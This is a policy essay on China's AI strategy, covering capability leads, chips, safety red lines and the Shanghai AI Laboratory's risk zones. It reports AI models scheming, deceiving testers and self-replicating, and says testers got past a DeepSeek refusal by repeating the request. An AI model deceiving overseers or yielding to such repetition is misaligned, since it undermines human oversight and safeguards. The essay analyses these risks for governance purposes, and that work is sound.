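Compounding alone doesn't make a lead permanent, however. If two laboratories follow the same path, the follower stays the same length of time behind, no matter how fast capability grows. Suppose two laboratories each double their capability every year, and the leader is one year ahead, at 8 units against 4. Suppose also that a model at 8 units speeds up research enough for capability to double every six months. A year later the leader is at 32 and the follower is at 8, so the leader has gone from twice as capable to four times as capable. But the follower now speeds up too, and it reaches 32 one year after the leader did.

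The delay itself grows only if the follower is on a slower path, perhaps because it has fewer chips. Alternatively, the leader could use its period of greatest advantage to do something the follower can't undo. This is what American officials mean by a "decisive strategic advantage". Matt Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts superintelligence would give China one, and that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept.

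A follower may also advance faster, because copying is easier than discovery. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States with about a twentieth of the computing power. If those figures are right, a very large gap in computing power has so far caused only a modest delay. Liang also expects Anthropic's early lead in coding agents to disappear soon.

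This evidence comes from a period when people still did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, the number of chips a laboratory has will determine how many AI researchers it can run at once, and a laboratory with a twentieth of the chips could take much longer to catch up. Liang may therefore be right that today's leads are short-lived, but future leads may last longer, as the early-action camp expects.

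DeepSeek's history gives some support to each side. It started in 2023, after ChatGPT, and Liang says it had little money, few chips and no reputation, so it seems to have made up for a late start through effort. But according to Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026), its parent, High-Flyer, had set up an AI division in 2019. The team that caught up so quickly had already spent several years preparing, at a time when nobody could have known what the work would be for.

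Zhang's example of a lead that effort could not overcome was internet search. He said Google held 90% of the market, while Microsoft had won only 3% after more than twenty years of hard work. Li accepted that users are slow to leave a service they have come to depend on. Still, DeepSeek gained a great many users in early 2025 without trying very hard to attract them, so a latecomer with a good model can attract users much faster than Microsoft did.

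### Self-improvement in Chinese laboratories

Several Chinese companies now talk about AI that improves itself, but they mean quite different things by it. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.1 in April 2026 and said the model could work on one task for more than eight hours as it plans, acts and "self-evolves", according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). A model that revises its approach during a task is useful, but this isn't recursive self-improvement, which would require the model to help produce a better one.

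Tencent has a more direct claim to the term. A short web item, *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an agent that Tencent designed to learn while working on real AI development, scientific research and industrial problems. That is the agent's purpose, and outsiders would need to test it before anyone could say how much research it can do.

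Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, sounds much less hurried than the way the product was billed. He wants to build a long-term organisation in China to pursue AGI, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Leads Tencent's AGI Push As China Expands AI Ambitions*. In June, when critics said that Tencent had been slow, he called AI "a long-term game" whose second half was just beginning, as Zheng and Liao report in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'*. His position combines early commitment with the belief that a late start does limited harm, which is a convenient belief for Tencent because it started late.

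Qian argues that many Chinese scientists imagine a different kind of self-improvement from the American one. American laboratories mostly expect it to come through software, as AI writes the code for better AI. In the Chinese version, the loop passes through the physical world:

1. A model learns from images, sound and text together.
2. It builds a "world model", an internal simulation that predicts what will happen if it acts.
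3. A robot carries out the action, and the result becomes new training data.
4. The model updates itself and tries again.

Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, described a loop of this kind in an interview shortly before his company's stock market listing, which gave him an obvious reason to sound ambitious. But academics without that incentive say similar things. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with the virtual world through agents, and finally with the physical world through robots. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues for the last stage on the grounds that written data, however plentiful, contains only what people have already expressed, so a system needs to learn directly from the world to surpass people.

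If this theory is right, a sudden runaway lead is less likely, because robots and physical experiments are slow. That weakens the second step but strengthens the third, since a country can't quickly assemble factories, robots and years of physical data. A planner who accepts the theory would spend early on robotics, where China is strong, and worry less about matching American computing clusters. Local governments have already funded training camps where hundreds of robots are trained on everyday tasks.

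Qian points out that the theory also suits people who are short of chips, just as the software theory suits Americans who have plenty. That is a reason to look at what laboratories build as well as what they say, though it doesn't make either theory wrong. She gives two examples of Chinese work that looks very similar to the American approach. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither organization used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement.

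Both figures are self-reported and easy to overinterpret. Writing code is only one part of AI research, and the remaining 20% may include the hardest decisions. A count of new designs doesn't measure their quality, and Li Hang noted that earlier rivals to the transformer had faded at larger scale. The figures show that Chinese developers are automating parts of their own work, but not that the work has begun to accelerate itself.

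Liang is an exception to Qian's pattern. He puts robots after the singularity because he expects a self-improving system to solve physical intelligence. ChinaTalk reports that he also considers world models irrelevant to higher intelligence. So the Chinese laboratory best known for pursuing AGI is following something close to the American order, and disagrees with much of the Chinese scientific establishment about which investments to make first. This is a practical version of the dispute over *q*. If Liang is right, early spending on robots won't bring AGI any closer, although the robots may still be useful in factories.

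### Chips, power and people

The third step is clearly true of chips. 李 and 温 quote Liang as saying that DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as today's biggest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (about 7 billion dollars) of its new funding. The largest models use about 800 billion parameters, or weights, at a time, he said, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. Training a model of the larger size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting any used for research. DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series.

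Liang thinks the software for Chinese chips is improving but too few of the chips are being produced. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. New chip plants take years to build, so there is a strong argument for starting on them early. Someone who favours waiting on frontier models can accept that argument in full, because factories, hospitals and offices also need chips to run ordinary AI. The shortage therefore doesn't show that China should use the chips for a giant training run.

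The shortage may even be an argument against rushing. Export controls limit what Chinese laboratories can buy, so extra money spent today may mostly raise prices. At the 2024 panel, an audience member suggested that the state pool the country's best chips for one project. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, thought this might have worked under the planned economy but would be very difficult now. Liang complains that China has too many companies building foundation models, which scatters and wastes resources. He says two large firms and two small ones might be enough.

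Liang sees electricity as less of a problem. He expects China to have the most power and the largest production capacity, and eventually to sell AI more cheaply than anyone else.

The evidence on talent is mixed. Li Hang considered training people the most important long-term task and wanted more demanding undergraduate courses. Liang told investors that every young industry lacks skilled people for two or three years and then trains them. He gave the example of airline pilots, who take a long time to train and were scarce a decade or so ago. But he was answering a question about the wider industry, and top researchers may take longer to replace than engineers who install models. Liang also attributes differences in talent to computing power, because researchers with few chips can run few experiments. If he is right, investing in chips early would also help develop researchers.

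### Is the state already an early actor?

Beijing already spends some money on unproven frontier capabilities. It backs research institutes that openly pursue AGI, and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund joined DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June 2026. But the fund was not an early backer, since it invested alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL more than a year after R1 had shown what DeepSeek could do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion of the round's 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen.

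Analysts who study official texts disagree about how much further the commitment goes. In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Johnson argues that AGI is a top priority. The business magazine The Wire China has published the opposite argument, that China is not racing to AGI.

Qian takes a position between them and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She notes that the five-year plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. She also cites Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who says that China is focused on using AI for practical development problems. Most usefully, she observes that scientists who want to work on AGI describe their research in the language of AI+ because that is what officials fund. Officials who use scientists' phrases in their own texts, in turn, may not share the scientists' goals. Official language can therefore both hide AGI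 research and exaggerate the state's commitment to it.

The two readings are also partly compatible, because a government can treat AGI as important and still decline to race for it, just as it can fund fusion research without expecting a power station next year. Spending and chip allocation would be better evidence than the wording of official documents. A racing state would concentrate a large share of its best chips on one or two training projects, but the five-year plan only calls for studying whether to build very large clusters. For now, Beijing's approach to AGI itself is closer to the cheap pilot study described earlier than to a full programme.

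Wuhan is the most interesting possible exception. A 2025 study of the city's AI programme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes Wuhan as a testing ground for a national rollout of embodied AI in industry, commerce, science and the supervision of social life. The systems are supposed to grow more capable as they work with real data from the city. The researchers see this as an alternative route to AGI that relies less on ever larger language models.

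If that is the plan, it is early action on a large scale, and it would also make China less dependent on a single technical path. But a city that only wanted better traffic control, more productive factories and closer surveillance would buy much the same equipment. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know whether data from Wuhan's streets and factories is used to train a general model, and whether that model then improves at tasks it wasn't trained on. Lists of projects and institutes don't provide this information.

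### Military planning

The armed forces can plan for AI in war without taking a view on AGI. China's defence white paper of July 2019 said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese term, 智能化, is often translated as "intelligentised" and means using AI throughout weapons, command and logistics. The white paper set general goals of completing mechanisation by 2020, modernising the forces by 2035 and having a world-class military by mid-century, but it gave no separate target or budget for AI. It also said that the military still lagged far behind the world's leading forces.

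There is good evidence that the Chinese military buys AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI. The contracts covered uses such as intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment will need repair, and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. These are specialised applications of the kind Li Hang defended, and none needs a frontier model.

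There is much less evidence of results. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its AI systems haven't been tested in one. Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defence experts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that many worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. The military started planning early, but five years after the white paper many of these experts still doubted that its systems would be reliable in combat.

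## The case for preparing for frontier risks early

The case for preparing early for the dangers of frontier AI is that some harms can't be undone, safety methods take years to develop, and rules written after a crisis come too late to prevent it. Prominent Chinese scientists, including some who run laboratories that build advanced models, have argued along these lines since at least 2021.

In the planning rule, an irreversible harm makes *d*, the loss from delay, very large. Suppose a basic safety programme costs 1, a late response costs 10 and the delay causes a loss of 1,000. Even if early safety work has an 80% chance of being useless, preparing is cheaper whenever the danger has more than about a 0.5% chance of arriving. But the same arithmetic would justify preparing for almost any disaster someone can imagine, so a convincing case also has to show that early work has a real chance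 of helping and that its cost stays low.

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, distinguishes sudden risks, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers, according to Logogram. A sudden risk gets everyone's attention at once, though perhaps too late. Gradual risks are hard to measure and may never produce a single event that prompts officials to act.

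Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was thinking mostly of unreliable neural networks, biased algorithms and deepfakes, and at the time he dismissed the idea that anyone would misuse AI to make weapons. But his remark supports Catherine Thorbecke's reply to Eric Xu, because he saw a control problem even in weak models.

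### The 2021 paper

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) traced the danger to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people can't control. They argued against relying on testing alone because an AGI could choose its behaviour strategically, so good conduct during early tests wouldn't show what it would do later. They also complained that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI.

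While AGI is still a research project, they call for better theory of how deep learning works, explicit rules limiting what a system may do, monitoring that can interrupt it, and common standards for design, training, data and security. Once AGI is in use, they want protection against misuse and design errors, and systems whose motives and values developers have chosen in advance. They also ask for international cooperation and more trained specialists, but they don't name an agency to carry out any of these proposals.

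The paper is weak as a research plan. Logogram points out that the authors recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but also say that reproducing human values would be extremely difficult without emulating a whole brain. They also treat computers that imitate the brain's electrical signals as a basic route to AGI, whereas today's frontier models are language models. This is an example of preparing in the wrong direction, the chance of which is *q*. The paper's general advice has held up better than its technical details, especially the warning that a system might behave differently when tested. The paper also shows that Chinese researchers were discussing loss of control more than a year before ChatGPT.

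### Red lines

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In July 2024 he told a Shanghai conference, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

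Twenty-four experts signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
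- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The ban on deception protects the other four, because a system that can fool its testers can hide violations of the rest. The line on self-improvement permits more than it seems to. The model that Liang Wenfeng hopes will build its own successor wouldn't cross it if people approved the work and assisted with it. The signatories didn't define "assistance", so a laboratory could argue that an engineer who signs off each new version is providing it.

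To enforce the lines, the signatories want governments to register models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross a line. Countries would lose access to global markets if their domestic rules failed an international audit. The signatories also want developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued after a later meeting, repeats the demand that developers show national authorities their systems won't cross a line.

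Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance both signed the red lines, although neither had previously voiced major concern about frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* adds that the statement contains no binding requirements, so their companies didn't commit to concrete measures. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists also presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically. Officials can easily express enthusiasm at a meeting, but the access itself has some value in a system where advisers matter.

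### The plan in *Science*

Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, another Tsinghua professor, co-wrote a fuller plan with Bengio, Hinton and others, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the American journal *Science* published on 20 May 2024. The paper argues that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation" and estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

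Supporters of early preparation argue that safety problems are unlikely to disappear as models improve. More computing power usually makes a model more capable, but some kinds of reliability don't improve with size, and others get worse. Larger models are also harder to interpret. Tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at a task may manage it in a slightly different setting or after more training.

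The most useful proposal is for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Strict requirements apply if progress is fast and relax if it slows. People who disagree about *p*, the chance that dangerous AI arrives, can still agree on such a rule because its heaviest burdens apply only if the capability appears.

The paper also calls for developers to write "safety cases", structured arguments backed by evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Aircraft and medical device makers already do this. The case is easy to make for a weak system and gets harder as systems become more powerful. Until regulations are ready, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which state what they will do if a test finds a particular danger. Governments should prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, to halt it when necessary, and to require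 security that can withstand hackers working for other states.

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published the paper with a Chinese translation, which is milder in places. The translation omits the recommendation that regulators require whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and it renders "license" as 管理 ("manage"). The translators shortened other passages too, so they may only have wanted to save space. But a Chinese official who read only the translation wouldn't learn that Yao and Xue had endorsed legal protection for whistleblowers.

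### Open weights

These plans fit poorly with the way many Chinese laboratories release their models. The red-lines signatories want governments to be able to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models, but nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights.

Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the statement, argued at the Beijing panel the same month that open models are easier for outsiders to review. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, made a similar argument in 2025 against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the *Science* paper. They have a point, but developers cannot withdraw an open model after someone finds a flaw in it. The argument from irreversibility therefore favours especially strict testing before an open release. Zhang seems to accept at least part of this, since he also said every AI model should pass a safety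 certification before release.

In March 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a proposed AI law that would have required developers to register "critical" AI systems and test them every year. Developers of AGI would also have had to align it with human values. But the draft exempted free, open-source models from the whole law, which could have included some of the most capable models in China. Concordia AI reads the draft as friendlier to development than an earlier one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

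### How much to spend

At the same panel, Zhang Hongjiang compared AI with nuclear power. He said he had once heard at a closed-door meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety. If so, he asked, shouldn't the AI field put 10% or 15% into safety, since AI might also lead to human extinction?

The 95% figure is hearsay. Zhang believed it, but Bit Wise's translation of the panel gives no speaker, study or country for it. Even if the figure is accurate, it comes from an industry where regulators can refuse to let a plant open, so it partly reflects what the law requires. Safety spending is also harder to separate out in an AI budget, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could reach 15% by relabelling work it already does.

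Zhang's figure is lower than the one third he had signed up to earlier that month, as Concordia AI noted, but it was still ambitious by Chinese standards. That March the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government funder, offered 38 million yuan for research on explainable and general AI methods, split into 25 grants of 800,000 yuan and six of 3 million yuan. Safety was only one of the programme's topics. If DeepSeek spent all 50 billion yuan of its 2026 funding round on research, Zhang's lower figure would mean 5 billion yuan for safety, more than 100 times the programme's total.

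These proposals also raise *c*, the cost of preparing, well above that of a safety framework or a set of tests. For a laboratory that already has too few chips, giving up a third of its research budget is a serious sacrifice.

### Xue Lan in 2026

Xue Lan restated the case in an interview that *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published at the end of July 2026. In the translation by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, he divides AI risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and says loss of control worries him most. He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear.

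He calls advance preparation "essential" because past experience won't solve the new problems. He says societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a technology, but now one can arrive like a tsunami. Lawmakers have to be careful and deliberate, so governance tends to lag behind.

Xue is firmest about self-improvement. He says the world must avoid the stage where AI goes through the whole cycle without engineers, because nobody could know how capable it might become. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, Xue described this danger without supporting or rejecting a pause.

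Part of the interview undercuts his argument. He says no other country is as proactive as China, but his evidence is that it quickly introduces laws "when a problem emerges", which is a fast form of wait-and-see by the definitions used here. This may be because he was speaking to a Party newspaper, in an interview where he also praised Xi's foresight. He had been more specific in a March 2024 magazine interview summarised by Concordia AI. He suggested then that countries agree on minimum safety rules for shared dangers such as loss of control, much as they do for civil aviation, and that each country might deal with ordinary social risks itself.

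### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an international AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes Britain and the United States announced in 2023. Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry, MIIT. One of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little record in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industrial development.

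The association's main job is to speak for China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, although several members do. At the launch it circulated a document that called for ways to curb the spread of dangerous models and "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause catastrophic or existential harm. The Chinese version calls for early warnings but doesn't mention thresholds.

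Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its phone number and address were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. The British institute had started with 50 million pounds a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu Ying said that CnAISDA had government support, but it was unclear which part of the government supported it or what authority it had as a result. The association's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

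Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July to be an early test of the association's influence. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This made the subject more prominent, but the association still had no power over developers.

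### How yellow and red lines work

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in turning such warnings into a procedure. Its director, Zhou Bowen, promotes what he calls the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The law is more of a slogan than a measurement, because safety and capability have no common unit.

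The thresholds that go with it are more practical. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a "yellow line" that a model crosses before it reaches a "red line" of extreme danger. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, and models above it need stricter safeguards. The laboratory and Concordia AI later built a risk framework around these lines, and the laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The procedure has four steps:

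1. Testers describe a risk by where people will use the model, where the threat comes from and which ability makes the harm possible. For self-replication, these might be a server with internet access, the model itself and the skill to copy its own weights.
2. They set a red line, which marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line, which gives early warning.
3. They test the model and place it in a green, yellow or red zone.
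4. The zone determines the response. A green model can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red one, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory tested recent frontier models in seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line. The more detailed results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* were less comfortable:

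| Risk area | Where the models stood in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Testers couldn't rule out yellow for most |

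The biological and chemical result doesn't mean that most models were dangerous, and the testers said they would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to claim more. A cautious developer would still treat such a model as yellow, since an early-warning line is meant to prompt action before the evidence is complete.

The yellow line has to be far enough below the red line to leave time to build safeguards. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and the safeguard against it takes a year to build. The ability will double twice in that time, so the yellow line has to be at a quarter of the red-line level. If testers check only every six months, a model could cross the yellow line just after one test and its ability could double before the next, so the line has to be at an eighth. These numbers are invented, but they show how a yellow line that gives enough warning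 when progress is slow can give too little when progress speeds up.

Test results also go out of date quickly, so the all-green results from 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The laboratory released version 1.5 of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. The same month, researchers led by Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published their own set of frontier-risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026, and an August post about it, listed on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

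### What companies report

Companies' safety practice is less impressive than the research. Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. No Chinese law requires firms to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

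The count measures what companies disclose. A firm could test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish the results of easy tests. Still, the count compares poorly with what companies have promised. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments from an industry alliance that MIIT guides.

CAICT may increase disclosure. It invited companies to register for safety assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). But registration is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly has a good reason not to register.

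DeepSeek is the hardest company to judge. It failed the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), along with the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and a survey. None of the three companies that failed answered the survey. Alibaba didn't answer it either but did not fail, so not responding can't by itself explain DeepSeek's grade.

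If DeepSeek runs safety tests that it doesn't publish, as some reports suggest, it gets little credit for them under this method. That may be unfair to the company's engineers, but outsiders can't check the methods or learn from the findings of private tests. This matters more for DeepSeek than for most developers, because people who download its models have to choose their own safeguards.

### Symbolic, imported or powerless?

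Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about safety largely to look like far-sighted members of a global elite, especially if they took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say. But Logogram rejects the idea that Chinese experts' talk about safety is a performance for foreigners, because most of the statements were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many speakers had only Chinese audiences.

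How an institution spends its money is better evidence of its commitment to safety than its leader's sincerity. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, and later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. Yet BAAI, which he chairs, hasn't produced much safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has one of the largest and best safety research groups in the country. Even there, Logogram finds that the training of one model, which Zhou presents as an example of building safety in from the start, doesn't obviously differ from that of ordinary models. So the objection is fair only for some institutions.

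Many of the ideas came from abroad, though the origin of a safety test has no bearing on whether it works. The 2021 paper takes much of its vocabulary from Western writing on superintelligence, the yellow line builds on the American company Anthropic's safety policy, and Chinese experts grew keener on a safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs. But the interest isn't entirely imported. In 2015 Huang was already writing about machines that could surpass the human brain, though he was hopeful about them then. Chinese media have dismissed American warnings as "fear marketing", but that charge doesn't fit Chinese scientists well, because they have no American models to sell.

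The lack of authority is the most serious weakness. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* found that official summaries of the main sessions at a state-backed internet conference in late 2025 barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety. Experts drove the discussion of frontier risks there, with little visible support from political leaders. Singer and colleagues see signs that CnAISDA's members have influenced Xi, because the Politburo's April 2025 session called for risk warning and emergency response systems. Shared language like this is weak evidence of influence, as with Zhou's phrase about generalist and specialist models.

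A better reply is that tests and trained staff are useful before anyone has the power to enforce the results. If Beijing decides to act after an accident, officials could adopt a working set of tests in weeks, whereas building one from nothing might take years. Having the tests ready lowers *k*, the loss from responding late, even if every official ignores them until then. It doesn't help with a danger that arrives without warning, or make anyone respond to the warnings testers already have. The Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, which under its own framework meant stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but it had no power to impose either on other companies.

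## The case for waiting and concentrating on execution

A planner can agree that frontier AI matters and still want other countries to build it first. Supporters of waiting give four reasons: AI's benefits come from people using it, so effort should go into deployment; a follower spends less than a pioneer; the dangers that American laboratories describe are still some way off for Chinese ones; and the people who describe those dangers have something to gain. The reasons are independent, so someone can reject three of them and still have a case for waiting.

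### Value from use

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who regularly exchanges views with officials at the NDRC and MIIT, made the argument about use in *China's AI Strategy* in September 2025. He compares American AI to a Daoist adept who hopes to become immortal in a moment of enlightenment, and Chinese AI to an old craftsman who keeps improving at particular trades. He says Chinese companies put AI to work in mines, ports, workshops and hospitals and earn money from customers from the start. American companies, in his view, depend on investors who believe in a "singularity" that may never come, because AI might keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

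Di's main example is MegaRobo Technologies, which sells automated laboratories to makers of drugs, chips and energy equipment. The laboratories run and adjust experiments around the clock, and he reports high sales and impressive profits. But he visited by invitation and gives no figures, and one company's success is weak evidence about the whole economy.

Gong Ke of Nankai University gave the official version of this argument at Davos in January 2026, where he said the AI+ text leaves out AGI and chips. According to Geopolitechs' transcript, he explained that Beijing puts more emphasis on diffusion and wants to move AI "from chat to product to services". He overstated the omission, since the State Council's Opinions do include a line supporting work on AI chips, but the adoption targets clearly show the emphasis on diffusion.

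This is a good argument for spending on deployment, but it only counts against frontier research where the two compete for the same chips and engineers. Di does not want to wait on deployment. He wants the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. That conflicts somewhat with his praise for companies that fund themselves from what their customers pay. Although he is sceptical of a sudden leap to superintelligence, he expects AI and robots to become powerful enough to take most jobs, including building and maintaining robots.

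Di advises investors to wait. He expects AI speculation to peak between 2026 and 2030 and the bubble to burst afterward. He tells investors to move into gold, silver and yuan, since "it will not be too late" to buy into the surviving projects once prices have fallen. That may be sound advice for them, because they can buy shares in a survivor quickly, but a country that has let its laboratories and chip plants lapse can't buy them back so easily. The loss from delay (*d* in the planning rule) is therefore much larger for the country.

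### Letting others pay for the mistakes

A pioneer pays for the experiments that fail as well as the one that works. Suppose five approaches look promising, each costs 10 to try, and only one succeeds. A pioneer who tries them all spends 50, while a follower who learns which one worked spends 10, plus any loss from being late. Following therefore lowers the cost of a late response, *k*, and nearly removes *q*, the chance of going in the wrong direction.

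Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, claimed an even larger saving at Davos, saying that the company had built models comparable to those of frontier laboratories with 1% of their resources. She gave no accounts to support the figure, and the saving isn't all due to following other labs, because Moonshot also did its own research on training methods. It says it was the first to make Muon, an efficient training algorithm, work on a large language model.

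One way to follow is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, but it may have limits. The British and American governments' testing institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model, but it was far behind the leading American models and couldn't manage the hardest attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may be the reason. If so, a distilled model can do much of the leader's routine work and still fall short on the most difficult tasks. American companies can also try to block distillation, and Qian reports that people in Washington are calling for measures against it.

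The fast-follower argument is weaker for safety. Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories expect to piggyback on American alignment and security work, but there is little sign so far that they have succeeded. Testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, British testers overcame the refusal by repeating the request a few times. The Next Web headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes the same contrast for open models in general.

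Part of the problem is that the best-known safeguards don't work on open models. A closed developer controls access to its model, so it can monitor users, filter dangerous requests and ban people who misuse the system. A company that publishes its weights gives up that control. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. So a Chinese laboratory that releases its models openly would be unable to use many American safety methods, even if it received all of them for free.

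### How much warning a follower gets

Waiting for a warning can take fewer resources than preparing now, as the earlier planning-rule example showed, but only if the warning comes early enough. The lag between an American model and its Chinese equivalent is a rough measure of the time available. Several organisations have measured this lag, using different methods.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one capabilities index. On this index, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading model from January to late May 2026. This estimate is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

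The size of the gap also suggests a longer delay. The best open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch's researchers add that four months is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers couldn't practise on, and leading companies don't always release their strongest models.

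Open models and Chinese models are different groups, though the best open models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a method from school examinations to compare AI models. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Using 35 models and 16 sets of tasks, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

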